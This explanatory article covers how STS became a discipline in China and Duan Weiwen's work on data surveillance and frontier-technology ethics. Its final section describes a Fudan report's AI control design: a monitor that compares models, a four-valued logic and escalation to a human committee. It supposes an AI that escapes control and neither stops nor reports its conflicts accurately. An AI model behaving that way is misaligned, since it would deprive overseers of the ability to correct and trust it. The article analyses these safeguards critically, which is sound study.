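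People in the field were also attached to the older name. Zhang Mingguo, who directed an STS institute at Beijing University of Chemical Technology, wrote in 2001 that the dialectics of nature was losing ground to new interdisciplinary subjects. Many colleagues hoped that a better name would revive the field, but they feared losing its political standing, its traditions and the reputation of its societies and journals. Zhang suggested that the discipline could change its name while its organisations kept theirs.

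Santos and colleagues collect several objections from opponents inside and outside philosophy. The historians of science Wu Guosheng and Liu Dun wanted STS to remain an open meeting place for many disciplines. Li Zhangyin, a philosopher at Shandong University, worried that a large new discipline would harm smaller ones such as the sociology of science. Guo Guichun and colleagues suspected philosophers of science and technology of planning to protect their high status. Guo Yuanlin went further in 2007 and argued that the plan used a Western label to legitimize traditional Marxist disciplines.

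The suspicion about motives has some basis, because many supporters wanted Chinese Marxism to be a foundation of the new discipline and most worked in philosophy departments. But it does not refute their practical argument, which gained some support when Tsinghua's institute later closed. Official status would probably have made the institute safer but would not have guaranteed its survival. Hong notes that universities also closed weak disciplines that the ministry recognised.

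The debate ended in 2005 without agreement. The Chinese Society for the Dialectics of Nature had set up a committee for *kexue jishu xue* in 2003, and a few years later it added one for "science, technology and society", with separate conferences. Santos and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tried to combine them. Yin was not a leading participant on either side, but kept the phrase "science, technology and society" for the 2007 textbook, and the centre never changed its name.

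### A branch of the history of science

When Santos and colleagues wrote their history of the dispute, they saw no prospect that STS would soon become an independent discipline. In 2024 the Ministry of Education recognised STS for graduate degrees, but only as one of eight branches of the history of science and technology. This placed it outside the philosophy departments that had campaigned for it.

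In *History as the driver of scientific research*, Zeng and Huang (2024) think this placement suits China. Many Chinese historians of science in the twentieth century wrote highly technical work, which scientists could use as a review of earlier research or a source of ideas. Their work was therefore directly useful to science and, through science, to society. But they add that this tradition has become marginal in recent decades, so it is unlikely to be the ministry's main reason. A simpler possible reason is that the history of science already had the top rank in the official list and could take in a new branch.

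The National Social Science Fund added STS as a separate grant category in 2025. On 13 June 2026, the Chinese Society for the History of Science and Technology founded a national STS committee at Beijing Normal University, during a symposium of more than 120 scholars. In *Institutionalising STS in China*, Wan (2026), the committee's secretary-general, traces the committee to a late 2024 initiative that more than sixty scholars signed. Its chair is Liu Xiaoting, apparently the scholar who published a textbook in 2008 under a title Yin had used a year earlier.

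The old disagreement about the meaning of STS has continued since the change in status. At the symposium, Zhang Li, the society's president, pointed out that the fund's category overlaps with academic STS but doesn't match it exactly. Zhang asked scholars to keep their critical approach and also to make constructive proposals. Wang Yangzong, the society's standing vice-president, hoped that the committee would one day become an independent society.

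It is unclear whether the CASS centre had any part in these changes. Wan doesn't mention the centre, and Duan Weiwen is not among the nine officers Wan names. CASS researchers may still belong to the committee, since its ordinary members come from more than 50 institutions.

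## How did the work turn to information technology, data and AI ethics?

The turn began in 2002 with Duan Weiwen's book on the ethics of cyberspace. By 2017 the work had extended to AI, and Duan started a national project on the "intelligence revolution" that year. Since then he has worked mainly on surveillance, profiling and people's control over their own lives. The danger of humans losing control of AI is discussed mainly in a 2026 Fudan University report, which Duan advised on but did not write.

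### Duan's career

Duan studied physics at Central China Normal University, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. Yu Guangyuan and Xu Liangying had also come to philosophy from physics. But they and their successors argued about what science implies for a general theory of nature, whereas Duan's first two books were about technology in daily life and on the internet. These are his main books and projects up to 2021, as the Berggruen Institute lists them:

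| Date | Book or project | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Truss up Time* (被捆绑的时间) | Technology and everyday life |
| 2002 | *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (网络空间的伦理反思) | The internet |
| 2014 | *Acceptable Science* (可接受的科学) | The foundations of contemporary science |
| 2017–2022 | Major project of the National Social Science Fund (智能革命与人类深度科技化前景的哲学研究) | The intelligence revolution and the "deep technologisation" of humanity |
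| 2020 | *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础) | Ethics in an information society |
| 2020–2021 | Berggruen fellowship | Facial recognition |

The book on cyberspace came out six years before the centre announced its translation series, which included a volume on the same subject, and long before the ethics of science and technology became popular in China. In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, Wang (2026), a doctoral student at Tsinghua, dates the boom to the 2018 scandal over gene-edited babies. Wang counted 7,103 papers on the ethics of science and technology in China's main academic journals up to 2024, about 60 per cent of them published from 2019 onwards.

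Duan led the project on the intelligence revolution as its "chief expert". The Berggruen Institute gave the project's dates while it was still running, so 2022 was the planned end and the work may have finished at another time. It is unclear whether the 2020 book came out of the project, or whether the project belonged to the office, the centre or neither.

For the fellowship, Duan planned to study what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to facial recognition. He also planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report that drew on China's own culture and philosophy. It is unknown whether that report was published.

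Duan headed both the office and the centre by the time of the fellowship, but the dates of his appointments and of his arrival at CASS are unknown. He may no longer hold either post. The Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes him as a research fellow at two other CASS bodies, the Cultural Development Promotion Center and the AI Research Promotion Center. Its biography of him mentions neither the office nor the centre. Duan may have moved, or the biography may omit some of his titles. No successor in either post has been confirmed.

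The office's other current staff are also hard to identify. Lei Huanjie works at the Institute of Philosophy and writes about the history of the discipline, so Lei probably belongs to the office, but this is unconfirmed. In *From "Scitech and Philosophy" to "Philosophy of Scitech"* (2024, English version 2025), Lei traces an "undercurrent" of Chinese thought about science and philosophy back to the modern period before the People's Republic. Lei wants the discipline to place itself between the sciences and the humanities. Lei's subject is very different from AI, so Duan's publications are better evidence of his own turn than of a turn by the whole office.

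### People under the "gaze of data"

Duan explained his view of data in a talk at an AI ethics forum in Hangzhou on 6 June, almost certainly in 2021, when he was a Berggruen fellow. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarises the forum's talks, including his.

Duan began with the idea that digital records make behaviour measurable. He took this idea from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions gain power over people by observing and classifying them. Only some organisations can do this measuring, and most people have little idea where the data come from or how they are used. Duan also drew on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies such as Google use records of behaviour to predict and influence what users do and to make a profit.

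A company doesn't need to understand its users to do this. Duan compared its methods with the "as if" philosophy of the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who held that people form ideas of the world to find their way around it rather than to copy it accurately. A platform can treat a user as if a description of them were true, as long as the description is useful.

In Duan's example, if more men than women like watching Argentinian football matches, a data system will probably label anyone who watches them as male. If 70 of every 100 viewers are men, the system mislabels the 30 women. That may be accurate enough for an advertiser, and the women will probably never see the label. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software works correctly.

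Duan was worried about lasting records, which could do more harm than a wrong guess about a football fan. He called data a new "skin" on which a person's contact with places and other people leaves traces. An unfavourable or suspicious trace becomes a "data scar" that the person can't remove. Institutions might then use people's past data to decide what opportunities those people get now and later, which he called "possibility management". They would not need to read anyone's messages, since the time, length and location of phone calls already reveal a great deal.

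Duan used the sociologist William Ogburn's idea of "culture lag" to explain why the law had not prevented this. Technology changes faster than the laws, beliefs and ethics that regulate it, and people can be harmed before these catch up. He mentioned a dispute over data at the carmaker Tesla. Driver assistance and self-driving cars need constant data about the road and the inside of the vehicle, so society can't have the technology without some surveillance. Duan concluded that society would need a new social contract to balance technical progress against risk. He wanted people's unease about data to prompt them to think about what kind of future they would like.

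Another speaker, Xu Ke of the University of International Business and Economics, offered a less sweeping answer, describing the protections in China's Personal Information Protection Law. Companies need informed consent for profiling and may not make a profile more detailed than necessary. People can turn off personalised recommendations. When a machine makes a decision about them, they should be able to get an explanation, refuse the decision or ask for a human to intervene. If these rights work, they would deal with many of Duan's cases, and the main task would be enforcing the law. Duan's social contract is also vague, since he didn't propose any terms or explain who would agree to them.

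Still, individual rights can't solve the whole problem. Peter Hershock of the East-West Center, an American research institution, argued at the forum that people can stop using a tool but have no "exit rights" from a technology, because it changes the society around them. For example, someone who refuses to buy a car with cameras still walks past other people's cars. Duan also thought social media's influence on particular users was less dangerous than the chance that platforms would learn to control public emotion and opinion. A user who switches off recommendations does little to prevent that. Xu Ke's remedies are therefore more convincing for false labels than for effects on society as a whole.

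Duan said that the technology could make government more efficient and help with many social problems, but he warned against "machine bureaucracies" and the belief that technology alone can solve such problems.

### The paper on deep-seated risks

By 2025 Duan was writing about a wider range of technologies and proposing policies. *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025) discusses the life sciences as well as AI. It starts from the "sociotechnical system", which means technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, whereas the talk had started from what data systems do to a person.

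By then, China had built institutions for the ethics of science and technology. Wang mentions a national ethics committee, a policy on strengthening ethical governance, and review procedures at universities and research institutes. Duan accepts that there has been institutional progress but thinks further progress depends on a better understanding of the risks.

Duan's argument has three steps. He first claims that new technology changes the sociotechnical system itself, so some of its ethical risks are structural. To take an example that isn't his, a hospital's ethics committee can check whether a diagnostic program protects patients' records. But if most hospitals adopt such programs, young doctors may never learn to diagnose without them. No single approval causes this, so a committee that reviews one project at a time is likely to miss it.

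Duan then describes ethical norms and perceptions of risk as a kind of collective thinking, made up of "provisional working assumptions" that the groups concerned keep updating as they gain experience. On this view, an institution that applies a fixed list of principles will fall behind the technology.

The last step is that people's perception of risk can change and affects how much room there is for innovation. Ethics can therefore create opportunities for research as well as restrict it. Yin Dengxiang also argued in 2008 that ethics would help China innovate, but mainly by improving scientists' conduct. Duan's reason has more to do with how a whole society understands risk.

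He proposes five measures to take before harm occurs:

- draw ethical boundaries around what scientists may investigate
- choose suitable thresholds in both ethics and law
- make governance more open and broader in scope
- improve the public's knowledge of the ethics of science and technology
- uphold proportionality, the principle that restrictions should be no heavier than the risk justifies.

The first two measures are in tension with the idea that norms are provisional. If a boundary is only a working assumption, researchers may press to move it whenever it gets in their way. Wang mentions calls to relax the rule that scientists may study human embryos in the laboratory for only 14 days. Duan could reply that a provisional rule still binds people until they revise it properly. This reply is good when mistakes are reversible, but weaker for a genetic change that passes to a patient's descendants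 or an AI system that nobody can shut down, because people may not get a chance to learn from the mistake. Proportionality could justify firmer limits in such cases, but Duan would need to specify them.

Wang instead criticises the field as a whole. Chinese research on the ethics of science and technology grew out of philosophy and still tends towards abstract principles, which Wang thinks give little guidance to the people who govern technology. Organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of guidelines on AI ethics between 2016 and 2022, but few concrete measures resulted. Wang recommends surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulations. The criticism applies fairly well to Duan's five measures, since a regulator who agreed with all of them would still have to work out where to set each threshold.

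But empirical research alone would not settle that question. Wang describes an analysis of social media in which some Chinese users reacted to the gene-edited babies by saying that national technological leadership mattered more than international ethical standards. A regulator can learn from this what those users think, but not whether they are right. The reaction is also awkward for Duan, because it suggests that a society may update its norms by weakening them.

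Duan's abstract mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control. *Ethical risks of frontier science and technology* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from CAS, includes disaster among its seven kinds of risk. The others are risks to safety, life, privacy, the environment and morality, and risks from combining technologies. Duan's structural approach could be extended to cover a gradual loss of control, for instance if many organisations, one by one, handed their decisions over to AI.

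### Advisory work and the Fudan report

The Berggruen Institute describes Duan as a deputy chairman of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China. It is unknown what he did on the committee or whether any government body followed his advice. He has also served on the editorial boards of two international journals, the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* and the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Xinhua reported that CASS opened an academic ethics review committee in July 2026 and issued trial rules for AI-assisted research, but there is no sign that Duan or the office took part.

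His role in the Fudan report is clearer. Two research bodies at Fudan University in Shanghai published it for the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to one of them, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the philosopher Yang Qingfeng led a team of twelve writers, and Duan was one of nine expert advisers. The others included specialists in law, technical standards and journalism. It is unclear which of the report's ideas, if any, came from Duan, so it is not good evidence of his own views.

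The subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses human abilities. In the Chinese edition, Yang and colleagues separate "empirical" risks from "ontological" ones. Empirical risks include misinformation, misuse and deception by AI. Ontological risks are changes in how people live and what it is to be human. This is broader than the usual English sense of "existential risk", which is human extinction or a similar permanent disaster.

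Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary risk management will fail for superintelligence. Risk management usually involves identifying a danger, estimating how likely and how harmful it is, and then trying to control it. But a danger that develops through long interaction between people and AI has no clear boundary, and its probability may be impossible to estimate. The AI may also change the feelings and judgement of the people assessing the harm.

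Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and died by suicide about two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues think it would be a mistake to explain the death only as a technical fault or as the user's psychological problem. They describe the relationship as a closed "bubble", the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's term for the intimate space between two people, and so they call the new kind of danger "spherical risk".

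The example only weakly supports their argument. Gemini was not a superintelligence, so the case shows at most that existing chatbots can be dangerous in this way. Researchers could also study the danger with ordinary methods, such as measuring how often users form these attachments and which safeguards help.

The proposed remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Duan had called for a new social contract in Hangzhou, but his was about how a society should live with surveillance, and the shared word "contract" isn't evidence that he supplied the idea. The Fudan contract is partly an engineering design. One part of the system monitors a model by comparing its predictions with those of a reference model. When the accumulated difference passes a threshold set by humans, a second part examines the conflict separately.

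The second part uses a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a machine with two conflicting instructions could conclude that any action is permitted. The value "both" lets the system mark and isolate the contradiction. If the system can't reconcile the instructions, it must suspend its decision and pass the matter to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.

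Yang and colleagues set two targets for this design. The system should detect more than 90 per cent of potential conflicts, and the committee should be able to understand and decide more than 95 per cent of those the AI translates for it. If the system only just met both targets, the committee could understand and decide roughly 86 of every 100 potential conflicts, and the other 14 could include the most serious ones.

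The report's Chinese edition treats whether humanity can keep overall control as the central ethical problem of superintelligence. But the design relies on an AI that stops when it should and describes its conflicts accurately, and an AI that had escaped human control might do neither.
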